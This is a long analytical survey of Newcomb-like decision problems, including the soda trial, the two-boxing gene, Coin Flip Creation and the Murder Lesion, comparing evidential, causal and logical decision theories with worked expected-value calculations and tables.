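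A commenter objected that the figure could not hold for people who had settled on EDT or CDT before the trial. They would eat the same ice cream whichever soda they got, so a strong correlation shows that few of the subjects were like this. The post's author answered that the soda might influence which theory a subject finds convincing. Most people who drank Chocolate Soda would then be attracted to evidential reasoning, and most who drank Vanilla Soda to causal reasoning. This is coherent, but, as the commenter replied, it applies only to people whose views the soda can still influence, and not to someone who settled on EDT last year, sticks to it, and so eats chocolate after either drink.

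That undermines the post's most striking argument, about long-run winnings. In the post's example, the correlation is 99.9999% and someone plays a million times. The post calculates that she can expect to win $999,999,000,000 if she always eats chocolate and $1,001,000,000 if she always eats vanilla. But the algorithm gives her each soda half the time. If she always eats chocolate, she will still drink Chocolate Soda only about 500,000 times and win about $500 billion. If she always eats vanilla, she will win about $501 billion. The correlation cannot be 99.9999% in either case. A comment on *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* makes the corresponding point about a group of people who all follow EDT. Half drink each soda and all eat chocolate, so within the group the choice has no correlation with the prize.

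In the soda trial, then, the one-boxers' appeal to their winnings favours vanilla, at least for people who keep to one theory. Someone who faces the choice once and suspects that the soda has swayed her reasoning can still make the post's argument. She can truthfully say that people who eat chocolate are usually millionaires, but that is because the soda made them rich and also made them want chocolate.

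Yudkowsky also uses the case to argue that EDT gives inconsistent advice over time. A binding decision made before the agent drinks anything is not evidence about which soda she will get. An EDT agent therefore values a commitment to vanilla at $501,000 and a commitment to chocolate at $500,000, and would pay up to $1,000 to stop herself from eating chocolate later. Once she has had the drink, she wants chocolate, even though the payoff for a given soda and ice cream does not depend on when she decides.

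*Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* replies that she should commit to chocolate if the earlier subjects also committed in advance and the 90% correlation held among them. But the algorithm assigns the sodas at random after the commitments, so the correlation could have held only by luck or through some further cause that the problem does not mention. Yudkowsky's criticism of EDT therefore seems correct. A TDT agent prefers vanilla both before and after drinking the soda.

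The post also describes a game closer to Newcomb's problem. Carriers of one gene live to 100, while carriers of another die of cancer at 40 on average. Omega, forum writers' usual name for Newcomb's predictor, correctly announces that everyone who presses button A has the first gene and everyone who presses button B has the other. The post recommends pressing A. A commenter objected that one needs to know how Omega manages to be right. Omega might offer the game only to people whose way of deciding already matches their genes, in which case pressing A only reveals which gene the player has. It might interfere with the players' answers. Or it might foresee the answers and alter the genes to match. A player has a good reason to press A only in this last case. An FDT agent would agree, since her genes depend on the output of her decision function only in that case.

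### The two-boxing gene

Caspar Oesterheld's two-boxing gene problem raises the same issue with Newcomb's boxes. In *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*, he supposes that a study has found a gene in most people who take both boxes in problems like this one, but not in people who take one. Omega looks only at the agent's DNA and does not model her. It puts $1,000,000 in box B if she lacks the gene and nothing if she has it. Box A contains $1,000 as usual. The agent does not know whether she has the gene.

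Oesterheld expects most of his readers to take one box, and he asks how they can justify chewing gum in Yudkowsky's problem, which seems to him to have the same structure. He suspects that people assume the gum gene produces a craving they can notice and override, though this is not part of the problem. He doesn't specify how his own gene works. It might, for example, make people comfortable with CDT or certain that they don't have the gene.

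He gives no figure for the strength of the correlation. Let p be the probability that the gene matches the choice, and suppose that it is the same for both choices. Then EDT recommends taking one box if

p × $1,000,000 > (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

that is, if p is greater than 0.5005. *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* derives the same threshold for the soda, and it is also the threshold for an ordinary Newcomb predictor. A CDT agent holds fixed her credence that she lacks the gene. If that credence is 50%, the values are:

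| How often the gene matches the choice | EDT: one box / two | EDT's choice | CDT: one box / two | CDT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 / $501,000 | two | $500,000 / $501,000 | two |
| 50.05% | $500,500 / $500,500 | either | $500,000 / $501,000 | two |
| 60% | $600,000 / $401,000 | one | $500,000 / $501,000 | two |
| 90% | $900,000 / $101,000 | one | $500,000 / $501,000 | two |
| 99% | $990,000 / $11,000 | one | $500,000 / $501,000 | two |

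A CDT agent takes both boxes at any level of accuracy, whatever her credence.

EDT can recommend taking one box even when most two-boxers lack the gene. Suppose that 1% of people have the gene, and that 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers take both boxes. Then about 8% of two-boxers have the gene, compared with about 0.1% of one-boxers. EDT therefore values one box at about $998,900 and two boxes at about $917,700.

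### Wei Dai's reply

Oesterheld assumed that TDT, like CDT, would recommend taking both boxes, because nobody simulates the agent. The first person to reply to his post argued that for UDT the answer depends on how Omega chose the gene. *Did EDT get it right all along?* attributes this reply to Wei Dai.

Dai compares two ways the world could be, only one of which is logically consistent, and treats the UDT agent's choice as determining which one. If UDT agents take one box, the genes that correlate with two-boxing are those that compel people to take both boxes or lead them to use some unrelated decision procedure. If UDT agents take both boxes, the genes that lead people to use UDT also correlate with two-boxing. The agent therefore cannot treat "a gene that correlates with two-boxing" as the name of one particular gene while she is deciding.

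An example with illustrative numbers shows why the method of selection matters. Of 1,000 people, 300 have a gene that makes them use UDT, and 200 have a gene that makes them take both boxes compulsively. The remaining 500 have neither gene and take one box. Omega might look for the most common gene among those that correlate with two-boxing, or it might pick a gene at random, without considering what anyone chooses.

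| How Omega chooses the gene | What UDT agents take | Gene Omega reads | Full boxes | Each UDT agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common gene linked to two-boxing | both | UDT gene | 700 | $1,000 |
| Most common gene linked to two-boxing | one | compulsion gene | 800 | $1,000,000 |
| At random, picks UDT gene | both | UDT gene | 700 | $1,000 |
| At random, picks UDT gene | one | UDT gene | 700 | $0 |
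| At random, picks compulsion gene | both | compulsion gene | 800 | $1,001,000 |
| At random, picks compulsion gene | one | compulsion gene | 800 | $1,000,000 |

If Omega picks a gene at random, a UDT agent gets $1,000 more by two-boxing, whichever gene Omega picks. If she one-boxed, the UDT gene would not be a two-boxing gene, so a world in which Omega had picked that gene would no longer match the problem's description. But Omega would still leave her box empty in that world. An agent who first updated on the correlation between Omega's gene and two-boxing could miss this, because she would no longer count such worlds. A UDT agent does not update, so she still counts them.

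If Omega searches for the most common gene, UDT agents change which gene it picks by one-boxing, and each gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. This depends on how common the UDT gene is. If only 100 people had it, Omega would read the compulsion gene whatever UDT agents chose, so they would do better to take both boxes.

Oesterheld answered that his problem already specified a search, since Omega looks at the two-boxing gene, or more realistically at the most common gene that correlates with two-boxing. He doubted that the random version was a Newcomb-like problem, because in most worlds Omega would look at something like a gene for nose size. Dai agreed that Oesterheld's version included the search, and said that this distinguished it from the chewing-gum problem, where nothing searches for genes that correlate with gum-chewing and then gives their carriers abscesses.

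Oesterheld was not convinced, and suggested that by refusing gum, a UDT agent could change whether other UDT agents chew it and whether they have the harmful gene. He is right about the chewing, but the claim about the gene doesn't follow. The agents' refusal would weaken the correlation between the gene and gum-chewing, as it would in Yudkowsky's analysis. It would not remove the gene from anyone's cells, and the gene would cause abscesses whatever it correlated with. Omega's gene, by contrast, affects the contents of the box only because of what it correlates with.

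### Markers and procedures

Many of Oesterheld's commenters thought the answer depended on what the gene does to its carriers. One of them imagined that every AI program contains a variable with the meaningless name TMP3. Programs tend to take one box if it is set to "true" and both if it is set to "false", and Omega checks the variable to decide whether to fill the box. A program that could inspect its own code could learn the variable's value and still take both boxes, without affecting what Omega had done. The commenter contrasted this with an Omega that works out what the program will do by reading all of its code, which is the program's reasoning and not just a variable that accompanies it.

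Another commenter similarly distinguished two ways Omega could know that a gene leads to two-boxing. Omega might have looked the gene up in a textbook, or it might know that the gene produces a certain chain of reasoning and have followed that reasoning to its conclusion. The commenter saw no difference between the second case and the original Newcomb's problem. An FDT agent would agree, because following the reasoning amounts to running her decision function.

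However, it isn't enough for the gene to shape the agent's decision procedure, since Yudkowsky's gum gene does that and TDT still recommends chewing. It isn't strictly necessary either. Suppose a factory stamps a blue mark on every robot that runs a certain program, and Omega has learned from experience which marks go with two-boxing. The mark doesn't influence how any robot thinks. But if the program had output "one box", all the robots with blue marks would have taken one box, and Omega would have filled their boxes.

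So two conditions must hold for a logical theory to disagree with CDT. The marker must identify the procedure the agent is running, and Omega's response to the marker must depend on that procedure's output. The gum gene and the soda may meet the first condition, but they fail the second, because the harm or the prize depends on the marker whatever anyone decides. TMP3 fails the first if programs with either setting can run the same procedure. Changing that procedure's output would then change the behaviour of both groups and give Omega no reason to favour a different setting.

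When both conditions hold, a TDT or FDT agent takes one box, as a UDT agent does. A CDT agent still takes both boxes, because the study is over and Omega has already read her DNA. A logical decision theorist doesn't need to be certain that the conditions hold to take one box. If d is the probability that her output determines whether the box is full, one-boxing has an expected gain of d × $1,000,000 and costs her $1,000, so d only has to exceed 0.1%. It could easily do so in Oesterheld's description, where Omega relies on a study of people facing problems like hers.

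One commenter said that the study in Oesterheld's problem serves as a simulation, provided that its subjects had similar information to the agent and made decisions in a similar way. Oesterheld had already considered and rejected this idea, arguing that if a study can count as a simulation, so can the studies in the standard medical cases, and it becomes unclear how TDT differs from EDT. The commenter accepted that the two theories are very similar when the evidence concerns the unknown output of the agent's own decision procedure.

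TDT and EDT still differ in the standard cases, even if the people in the study reasoned exactly as the agent does. A study of smokers may contain information about the output of her decision procedure, but the study's findings do not affect her lungs. A TDT agent therefore disregards the findings when she compares her options, while an EDT agent takes them into account.

The two-boxing gene is not a counterexample to the claim that logical theories agree with CDT in one-agent problems. If Omega's rule comes from observing people who run the agent's procedure, those people are in effect copies of her, and Omega is using them to predict her decision. Logical theories agree with CDT that she should take both boxes if the gene merely happens to correlate with two-boxing, because then nobody is predicting her. *Did EDT get it right all along?* criticizes Oesterheld for not specifying where the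 correlation comes from, which makes it doubtful whether his case is a Medical Newcomb problem. The criticism is fair, and the post addresses it by replacing the gene with a cause that fully determines the decision.

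## The Coin Flip Creation problem

As long as Omega learns its rule by studying people's choices, one can suspect that it is predicting the agent. In his 2017 post *Did EDT get it right all along?*, Johannes Treutlein tried to remove that suspicion by having a coin flip determine both the agent's choice and what is in the box. Omega offers an agent the usual two boxes and truthfully tells her that it flipped a coin when it created her. If the coin landed heads, Omega designed her to take one box in this very problem, and it put $1,000,000 in box B. If it landed tails, Omega designed her to take both boxes and left box B empty. She doesn't know how the coin landed or how Omega ensured her choice. It might have built EDT or CDT into her, or added one hard-coded rule to an otherwise ordinary brain.

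Treutlein offers this as a problem that EDT gets right and all causal and logical theories get wrong. An EDT agent reasons that if she takes one box, the coin must have landed heads and she gets $1,000,000. If she takes both, it must have landed tails and she gets $1,000. So she takes one box, and she would do the same if Omega sometimes failed to produce the choice it wanted, as long as the correlation remained high enough.

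An agent who follows CDT cannot affect the coin, so she holds her credence in heads at 50% and calculates

one box: 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000

both boxes: 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

She takes both boxes. FDT, as usually read, gives the same figures. The coin neither runs nor represents a decision procedure, so how it landed doesn't depend on what her procedure outputs. She treats her uncertainty about that output as separate from her uncertainty about the coin. The version of UDT that discards the lesion's correlation with smoking would also discard the coin's correlation with her choice. Treutlein objects that an agent who reasons this way and takes both boxes is, by definition, in the world without the money.

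### The parallel with the Smoking Lesion

The coin causes both the choice and the contents of the box, as the lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Treutlein sees no difference between the two causal connections, so he thinks that anyone who takes one box here should also refrain from smoking. He expects that some people who would smoke will be inclined to take one box in his problem because it resembles Newcomb's. He accepts the tickle defence for agents who notice what they want, but believes that an agent who has not noticed what she wants should use the evidence her act provides.

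A commenter objected that patients would then choose treatments based on confounded correlations. The commenter added that one could equally argue in reverse, by taking smoking to be correct in the medical cases and rejecting EDT for getting them wrong. This is logically fair, because if the two problems have the same structure, it follows only that they have the same answer. Treutlein still has to show that the right answer in his own problem is to take one box.

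### A second version with a simulation

Treutlein then changes one detail. Omega still flips the coin and creates the agent, but it then simulates her decision and puts $1,000,000 in box B only if the simulated agent takes one box. The coin still determines her choice, so one-boxers still find the million and two-boxers still find box B empty. EDT and CDT give the same values as before. But the contents of the box now depend on the output of her decision procedure, so an FDT agent values one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,000, and switches to one-boxing. Treutlein thinks UDT would probably switch too. He finds this curious, because every correlation between choice and payoff is the same in both versions.

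The two versions differ only in what would happen if an agent made the choice that Omega's design was meant to prevent.

| Coin and choice | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Heads, both boxes (never happens) | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Tails, one box (never happens) | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Tails, both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the design failed for one agent in a hundred, and these agents then did whatever their theory recommended. In the first version, they would average $501,000 by taking both boxes and $500,000 by taking one. In the second, they would get $1,000 by taking both and $1,000,000 by taking one. FDT recommends the better choice in each version, while EDT recommends one box in both, because nearly everyone who takes one box is still a heads agent. This is a good reason for FDT to treat the two versions differently.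 But in the problem as Treutlein states it, there are no such agents, and it is much harder to say whom the recommendation is for.

### Does the agent have a choice?

Many people who hear the problem object that an agent whose source code Omega wrote has no choice to make. Treutlein answers that physics determines everyone's choices, in Newcomb's problem as much as in this one, and that knowing this doesn't help anyone decide. Even an agent who knew all of her own source code would have to treat her decision as uncertain while she compared her options.

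One commenter made a more specific objection by imagining three teachers who raise orphans, one teaching CDT, one EDT and one a logical theory. Omega creates six children, three on heads and three on tails, and gives each teacher one heads child and one tails child. When the children face the boxes, the CDT teacher's pupils reason that they can't change the coin, and both try to take two boxes. One succeeds, but the other somehow takes one box and finds the million. The EDT teacher's pupils both try to take one box, but one of them takes two and gets $1,000. One of the third teacher's pupils also takes one box and the other takes two. Each teacher's two pupils therefore get $1,001,000 in total, an average of $500,500. The commenter concluded that EDT deserves no credit for the heads children's money, because Omega has separated what the children do from what they intend.

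Treutlein replied that Omega could use a subtler method, making the tails children unable to find EDT convincing, so that they would take both boxes without ever feeling thwarted. He joked that Omega might do this by making them think about teachers. He also thought the objection would apply to Newcomb's problem. Suppose that the predictor made its prediction ten years ago and the agent has since studied with one of the teachers. She feels free to choose, and afterwards learns that the predictor had taken her studies into account.

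The commenter answered that this depends on what the predictor examined. If the predictor worked out what she would do in the problem she now faces, including what she would learn in the meantime, she should take one box, because for all she can tell, she might be the agent the predictor is imagining. If the predictor only worked out what her younger self would have done in the traditional problem, her present reasoning no longer affects the prediction and she should take both. Treutlein mostly agreed, but did not think this contradicted his main points.

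Treutlein also raised the familiar complaint that a CDT agent imagines outcomes that cannot occur, while each history that an EDT agent considers is at least consistent. The commenter replied that all these theories assume an agent could take any available act, and saw nothing mysterious in this. A thermostat, for example, influences the future even though a sensor reading determines what it does. Treutlein conceded that this issue doesn't help decide between the theories.

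In 2022 the forum writer Heighn published a reply, *No, EDT did not get it right all along*. One of its readers explained that the difficulty is that Omega built its creations to ignore any advice they receive, not that they are deterministic. Decision theorists normally imagine an agent who asks what to do and then does it. A deterministic agent can still do this, because the answer is one of the inputs that determine her act. Heighn thought Omega's creations could still be agents if Omega had given them a decision theory that produces the act it wants.

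So Omega might override whatever the agent decides, or it might give her a way of deciding that leads to the act. If it overrides her, the example of the teachers is decisive, because advice to take one box and advice to take both are equally useless, and no theory does better than another. If it gives her a way of deciding, the example fails, because a tails child could not still be following EDT when she faced the boxes. Everyone who follows EDT at that moment has a million dollars, but this is because Omega creates such people only when it fills the box. It remains unclear whether an agent can take credit for this.

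### Heighn's defence of taking both boxes

Heighn thinks that FDT recommends taking both boxes and sees no problem with that. On tails, the agent gets only $1,000, but she would have got nothing by taking one box, so Heighn attributes the poor result to the coin rather than to FDT. On heads, Omega has turned her into a one-boxer, so she no longer follows FDT, and asking what FDT would have her do makes no sense. A comment on *Did EDT get it right all along?* defends FDT in the same way and adds that the decision is redundant because the coin settles everything.

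For this reason, Heighn denies that either version is a proper decision problem. In Newcomb's problem, Heighn prefers to ask which decision procedure one should run, since the predictor may have simulated it. The answer is a procedure that takes one box. The same question has no answer in Coin Flip Creation, with or without Omega's simulation, because the coin determines which procedure the agent runs.

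Heighn is right that the coin alone determines how much money the agent gets. But the claim that there are no FDT agents when the coin lands heads assumes that FDT recommends two boxes. If it recommended one, Omega could leave an FDT agent as she was on heads and would have to turn her into another kind of agent on tails. Heighn compares $1,000 with nothing, which is the right comparison for an agent who already knows that FDT takes both boxes and therefore that the coin landed tails. But to show that FDT should recommend two boxes, Heighn needs the calculation that gives $501,000 and $500,000, where the agent supposes that her procedure outputs "one box" and still gives heads a probability of 50%. Two other commenters on Treutlein's post denied that a logical decision theorist should keep the probability at 50%.

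### Proving that one box means a million

The first of them, who had spent years writing UDT out in logical formulas, thought that it would take one box. In this form of the theory, the agent looks for proofs about what follows from each of her possible outputs, and chooses the output with the best provable result. The description of Coin Flip Creation implies that

if she outputs "one box", she gets $1,000,000

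if she outputs "both boxes", she gets $1,000

The commenter said that UDT needs no other information. In particular, the agent doesn't have to prove that the million is there or that she will take one box.

When an FDT agent intervenes on her output, she disregards the fact that Omega designed her to match the coin. An agent who looks for proofs can use that fact, because she may use any premise that the problem supplies.

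The commenter added that UDT would take one box if the agent were egoistic but would be indifferent if she were altruistic. Treutlein had made a similar point about a quantum coin that creates equal numbers of heads worlds and tails worlds. An agent who cares only about herself would like to find herself in a heads world, but one who cares equally about the agents in both has nothing to gain. Whatever she does, there will be a one-boxer with $1 million in one world and a two-boxer with $1,000 in the other. Treutlein thought that in practice she might care less about agents whose decision-making Omega had tampered with, because they would use the money less well.

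### Which world contains the agent

The second commenter, Vladimir Nesov, explained how the agent's choice could matter without affecting the coin. He described a UDT agent as an abstract process that belongs to no particular world. A world can contain the process by running its program or by including someone who reasons about it, and the process then controls certain events in that world. The agent usually learns from the problem statement which events these are before she picks a strategy.

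In Coin Flip Creation, Omega puts only one-boxers in the heads world and only two-boxers in the tails world, and the two worlds are otherwise set up alike. If an agent's procedure outputs "one box", Omega will have put some other agent in the tails world instead. Nesov concludes that the agent is choosing which world to inhabit, and that the heads world "seems a bit better". Another commenter had treated this feature as a defect, and was wary of any problem that an agent who always takes one box could not face. Such an agent could face this problem on heads but not on tails, and Nesov's argument relies on that difference.

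Treutlein took this to mean that by choosing a decision algorithm, one also chooses where it runs. Nesov corrected him, saying that the algorithm is already written and that where it runs depends on what it decides. He compared the case to Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem in which an agent whose reasoning is too complicated loses control over a simpler predictor's prediction, so she must be careful about how she thinks as well as what she chooses.

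Write f for the agent's decision procedure. Nesov can grant Heighn that the coin doesn't depend on f, so that

P(heads | do(f = one box)) = 1/2

But an agent who is facing the boxes also knows that Omega has created someone who runs f. If she takes this into account after supposing that f outputs "one box", then

P(heads | do(f = one box), someone running f faces the boxes) = 1

The corresponding probability for "both boxes" is 0. On this calculation, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000, as under EDT. Whether f is present depends on its output, because Omega had to work out what f would output to know whether it suited the coin. If Omega just overrides its creations, it doesn't need to work out anything about f, and the argument fails.

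### Why logical theorists disagree

Logical theorists can give such different answers because they don't all mean the same thing by supposing that a procedure has a certain output. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a published conversation between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, shows how much these theorists leave unspecified. Scott Garrabrant, one of the researchers, classifies decision theories by three questions. Does the agent think of herself as an algorithm or as a physical object? Does she evaluate her options by conditioning, as in EDT, or by something like CDT's interventions? Does she update on her observations? He says FDT is mostly about the first question. His colleague Rob Bensinger agrees. He says Yudkowsky and Soares meant to remain neutral on the second, but explained FDT with causal graphs because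 they thought philosophers would find that easier. Soares recalls that Wei Dai never accepted the emphasis on causal graphs. Dai hoped for a theory in which agents condition on their uncertain beliefs about logical facts.

Treutlein's case forces them to answer the second question. An agent who intervenes on her output and cuts its link to the coin takes both boxes, while one who reasons from everything she knows, including how Omega designed her, takes only one. They also seem to disagree about the first question. Heighn writes of Omega changing "you" into a one-boxer, as if the agent could survive the loss of her decision theory. For Nesov, the agent is the procedure, so a creature with a different procedure is a different agent, and its money is not hers. That is why he thinks the choice is unimportant if the agent is altruistic. Altruism shouldn't make the choice unimportant to Heighn's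 agent, because she believes she can gain $1,000 without anyone else losing it.

### Must the one-boxers refrain from smoking?

Treutlein asked both commenters whether their agents would also refrain from smoking. The first would give a clear answer only if someone restated the Smoking Lesion with Omega in it and specified whether the agent was egoistic. Treutlein replied that he had devised Coin Flip Creation for this purpose, and guessed that the Smoking Lesion, once stated clearly, is no longer an argument against EDT. He suggested to Nesov that not smoking would make a UDT agent more likely to be in a world where she lacked the gene.

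Nesov's argument doesn't have this consequence for an ordinary lesion. Omega puts a procedure in the heads world *because* it outputs "one box". A lesion doesn't select procedures by their output. Even if it makes people run a particular procedure, as in Yudkowsky's analysis of the chewing-gum gene, carriers would still have run that procedure if it had given a different output. So if s is the procedure of an agent deciding whether to smoke,

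P(lesion | do(s = smoke), someone running s faces the choice) = P(lesion | do(s = refrain), someone running s faces the choice)

and she should smoke. Treutlein is right that the coin and the lesion have the same place in a causal graph. But if Omega works by choosing procedures, the coin's influence on the act passes through an examination of what those procedures would do, and the lesion's doesn't. An agent can therefore take one box in Coin Flip Creation and still smoke.

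The problem is harder for an agent who looks for proofs, because her choice depends on which premises she accepts. Take the perfect version of the lesion, in which all smokers and only smokers get cancer. If she assumes that this would be true whatever her procedure output, she can prove that she won't get cancer if she refrains, so she refrains. If she treats it only as a description of how other people have turned out, she can't prove this. With an ordinary statistical correlation, she can't prove anything either way, so she has to assign probabilities to her own possible outputs. Her choice then depends heavily on whether the correlation applies to agents like her.

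Treutlein thinks it must, because otherwise a study could not have found a correlation between UDT agents' genes and their smoking. He accepts that UDT would recommend smoking if the people in the study followed other theories or didn't know the study's results, but says EDT would too. His argument doesn't show that UDT agents should refrain from smoking, because a group of them with the same information and preferences would all make the same choice, so no study could find a correlation between their genes and their smoking.

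### Comparison with an updateless EDT

Treutlein suspected that a UDT agent who considers where she is likely to exist would choose by conditional probabilities. UDT would then be the same as an updateless version of EDT, at least in this problem and perhaps in all others. He would have welcomed this, since EDT seems easier to state formally. Updatelessness alone doesn't settle what the agent should choose in his problem, because she doesn't exist before the coin lands, and afterwards she has seen nothing that tells her how it landed.

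He tested the idea on an example of Soares's that resembles the cosmic ray problem, with gamma rays and a choice between a red box and a green one. He argued that if UDT agents who choose green exist only in worlds where a ray has struck, then a UDT agent should choose red. He noted that this condition was an assumption, and it is false in the cosmic ray problem. There, a ray reverses choices at random and doesn't affect which procedures exist in worlds without rays. If the agent's procedure output "take the $100", nearly all the worlds containing it would still be free of rays, so by Nesov's method she takes the $100. An updateless EDT that treats the act itself as evidence can still recommend the $1 to an agent who expects to take it. If it conditions on the output of her algorithm instead, it recommends the $100, as Nesov's method does.

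In the conversation with the MIRI researchers, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked for a case where FDT and updateless EDT disagree, and Nick Beckstead suggested the Smoking Lesion. Demski replied that he thought even EDT and CDT agree there. Garrabrant thought that updateless versions of EDT and CDT would differ only if the agent's beliefs were peculiar, because a good Bayesian reasoner can use the tickle defence. He added that all real agents are peculiar in this sense. If FDT leaves the coin at 50%, Coin Flip Creation is the kind of case Carlsmith wanted, because the agent doesn't know which procedure Omega gave her and so lacks the self-knowledge that the tickle defence requires.

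On Nesov's reading, the two theories agree about the original problem but can still disagree if Omega tells the agent how the coin landed. Nesov says she should then do what Omega designed her to do, because a procedure that follows the coin can exist in both worlds. Suppose Omega uses her procedure whenever it fits, and she gives no weight to money that goes to other agents. She could judge each policy in advance, counting a world without her as worth nothing. Or, like the updateless EDT that Demski described for his robots, she could assume that she exists and ask which policy would be the best news.

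| Policy on learning how the coin landed | Where she can exist | Value in advance | Value as news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box either way | heads | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Go along with the coin | heads and tails | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| Take both boxes either way | tails | $500 | $1,000 |

Judged in advance, Nesov's policy is best, because it adds a half chance of $1,000 to what she would get by always taking one box. Judged by what she would learn from it, always taking one box is much better, because she would learn that the coin had landed heads. But that policy doesn't bring her any more money when the coin lands heads, and only ensures that she is never in the tails world, where she would have received $1,000.

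## The Murder Lesion and a bet on the past

CDT has its own apparent counterexamples, including some in which nobody predicts the agent. If logical theories agree with CDT whenever nobody copies, simulates or predicts the agent, they should give the same bad advice in these cases. In the Murder Lesion, a hidden condition makes an act both more likely and more dangerous. In Ahmed's bet on the past, an agent bets on whether the distant past determined which bet she would take.

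### A lesion that spoils the agent's aim

The philosopher Andy Egan published the Murder Lesion problem in 2007. In it, an agent has a gun aimed at a despot called Alfred. If she kills him, life in her country will improve, but if she shoots and misses, he will make it much worse. Some people have a brain lesion that gives them the nerve to shoot but also makes their hands tremble, so that they miss. She does not know whether she has it.

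Suppose that a hit is worth 10, a miss −10 and not shooting 0. Her credence that she has the lesion is 0.1 to begin with and 0.9 given that she shoots. (These numbers are illustrative.) The value of shooting is then

CDT: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8

EDT: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8

Egan holds that CDT wrongly requires her to shoot. The forum post *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* highlights Egan's more general claim that one can systematically modify any counterexample to EDT into a counterexample to CDT. In the Smoking Lesion, the lesion causes cancer whether or not the agent smokes, so smoking is better with or without the lesion. In the Murder Lesion, the lesion does harm only if she shoots, so the better act depends on whether she has it. Treutlein's reversed robot payoffs share this feature.

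### Updating during deliberation

In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce (2011) denies that CDT recommends shooting. In his version, a miss is worth −30 and 20% of people have the lesion. Of those with the lesion, 80% can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss, while 10% of the others shoot and always hit. An agent who holds her credence in the lesion at 20% values shooting at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2. But out of 100 people, 16 shoot and miss and 8 shoot and hit, so two thirds of shooters have the lesion, and under EDT shooting is worth about −16.7.

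Joyce thinks it would be premature to act on the value of 2. He compares the agent to a blackjack player who calculates whether to take another card without first looking at her face-down card, even though she could easily look. CDT tells an agent to maximise expected utility, but only once she has considered all the freely available evidence about what her acts would cause. In the Murder Lesion, that evidence includes her evaluation of shooting. When she notices that shooting looks best, she becomes more confident that she will shoot, because she regards herself as free to do what she thinks best. That makes her more confident that she has the lesion, which lowers the value of shooting.

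She repeats this until the value of shooting no longer gives her any new information. Joyce borrows the model of deliberation from Skyrms, in which an agent gradually raises the probability of any act that looks better than average. It settles where her credence in the lesion is 0.25, because shooting is then worth

0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−30) = 0,

the same as not shooting. If the proportions of shooters and non-shooters with the lesion stay as they were, she will be about 32% confident at that point that she will shoot.

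Joyce concludes that she may shoot, refrain, or toss a coin of any bias to decide. He writes, "You can't go wrong in Murder Lesion, whatever you do!" He accepts that she will regret either choice, since neither is ratifiable. Deciding to shoot is evidence that she will miss, and deciding to refrain is evidence that she would have hit. Schwarz describes a similar response to another of Egan's cases. On that response, decision theory should aim to recommend a state of indecision in an unstable problem, not an act.

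Updating matters only if her evaluation gives her evidence about the lesion. Joyce imagines a device in her brain that has a 20% chance of switching the lesion on at the moment of choice. Her earlier inclinations are no evidence about what the device will do, so the expected value of shooting stays at 2 and she should shoot. Updating also makes no difference to what she should do if shooting is better in every state, as it is when Joyce changes the value of a miss to 1, making even a miss better than not shooting. In the Smoking Lesion, smoking is likewise better in every state.

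Joyce's reply shows that CDT does not require shooting, but many people think CDT should not permit it either. Joyce distrusts this intuition because people tend to prefer the status quo to a risk. If Alfred were on his way to murder ten innocent people and the agent could stop him only by shooting, some people would be less comfortable with not shooting, even if the differences in utility were the same.

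Levinstein and Soares are not persuaded. They imagine an almost perfect correlation, where nearly everyone who shoots has the lesion. A CDT agent who has finished deliberating would still shoot a quarter of the time, for an average payoff of about −7.5, while someone who never shot would get 0. They mistakenly say that she would shoot a quarter of the time however strong the correlation was. Her credence that she has the lesion always settles at 25%, but her probability of shooting can be higher or lower when the correlation is weaker. Their criticism still holds, because with Joyce's proportions, an agent who shot 32% of the time would average about −5.4.

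In *Smokers and psychos*, Ahmed (2010) defends CDT against Egan, although he rejects the theory himself. He argues that if Newcomb's problem does not refute CDT, Egan's cases do not either. Someone who takes both boxes has accepted that an act can be very bad news and still be right. But she knows that taking both is better whatever the boxes contain, while the agent with the gun cannot be sure that shooting is better. Ahmed's argument does not help logical decision theorists, who think that Newcomb's problem *does* refute CDT. They have to find out whether anything in the Murder Lesion depends on the agent's decision function, as Newcomb's prediction does.

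### What FDT recommends in Egan's cases

Levinstein and Soares say that the Murder Lesion is underspecified for FDT. If we take CDT's causal graph and replace the agent's act with the output of her decision function, the arrow from the lesion leads into that output. But a lesion cannot change what a fixed function returns for a fixed input. So if the lesion affects whether she shoots, her act must depend on more than the function, and the story does not explain how the lesion and the function combine to produce it.

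They give one way of filling this in. Everyone is born with one of two algorithms, and the lesion makes it likelier that a person has the first. With probability y, the first shoots automatically and the second refrains automatically. Otherwise, both do whatever FDT recommends. FDT's output makes no difference to people who act automatically, and among the rest the lesion is as common as in the population, at 20%. Outputting "shoot" therefore adds

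(1 − y) × [0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30)] = 2 − 2y,

which is positive whenever y is less than 1. FDT recommends shooting, and the agent has no reason to change her mind as she deliberates, because the output of her function is not evidence about the lesion in the cases where it controls her act.

This specification does not fit the story very well. If FDT outputs "shoot", the shooting rates of people with and without the lesion must add up to at least 100%, but the story gives 80% and 10%. Those rates are possible only if FDT outputs "refrain" or if the people they describe do not follow FDT. Critics have called the Smoking Lesion ill posed because of similar doubts about whose choices the statistics describe.

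Joyce writes that eight in ten people with the lesion "can bring themselves to shoot", which suggests another specification that is not in Levinstein and Soares's paper. Suppose that anyone with enough nerve does whatever her decision function outputs, and that anyone without enough nerve cannot shoot. The lesion then influences whether the output makes a difference to what she does. The table gives the results of both specifications, with y set at 0.9 so that the first specification matches the stated rates when FDT outputs "refrain".

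| How the lesion works | FDT's output | People with the lesion who shoot | Others who shoot | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic algorithms | shoot | 90% | 20% | −3.8 |
| Automatic algorithms | refrain | 80% | 10% | −4.0 |
| Nerve | shoot | 80% | 10% | −4.0 |
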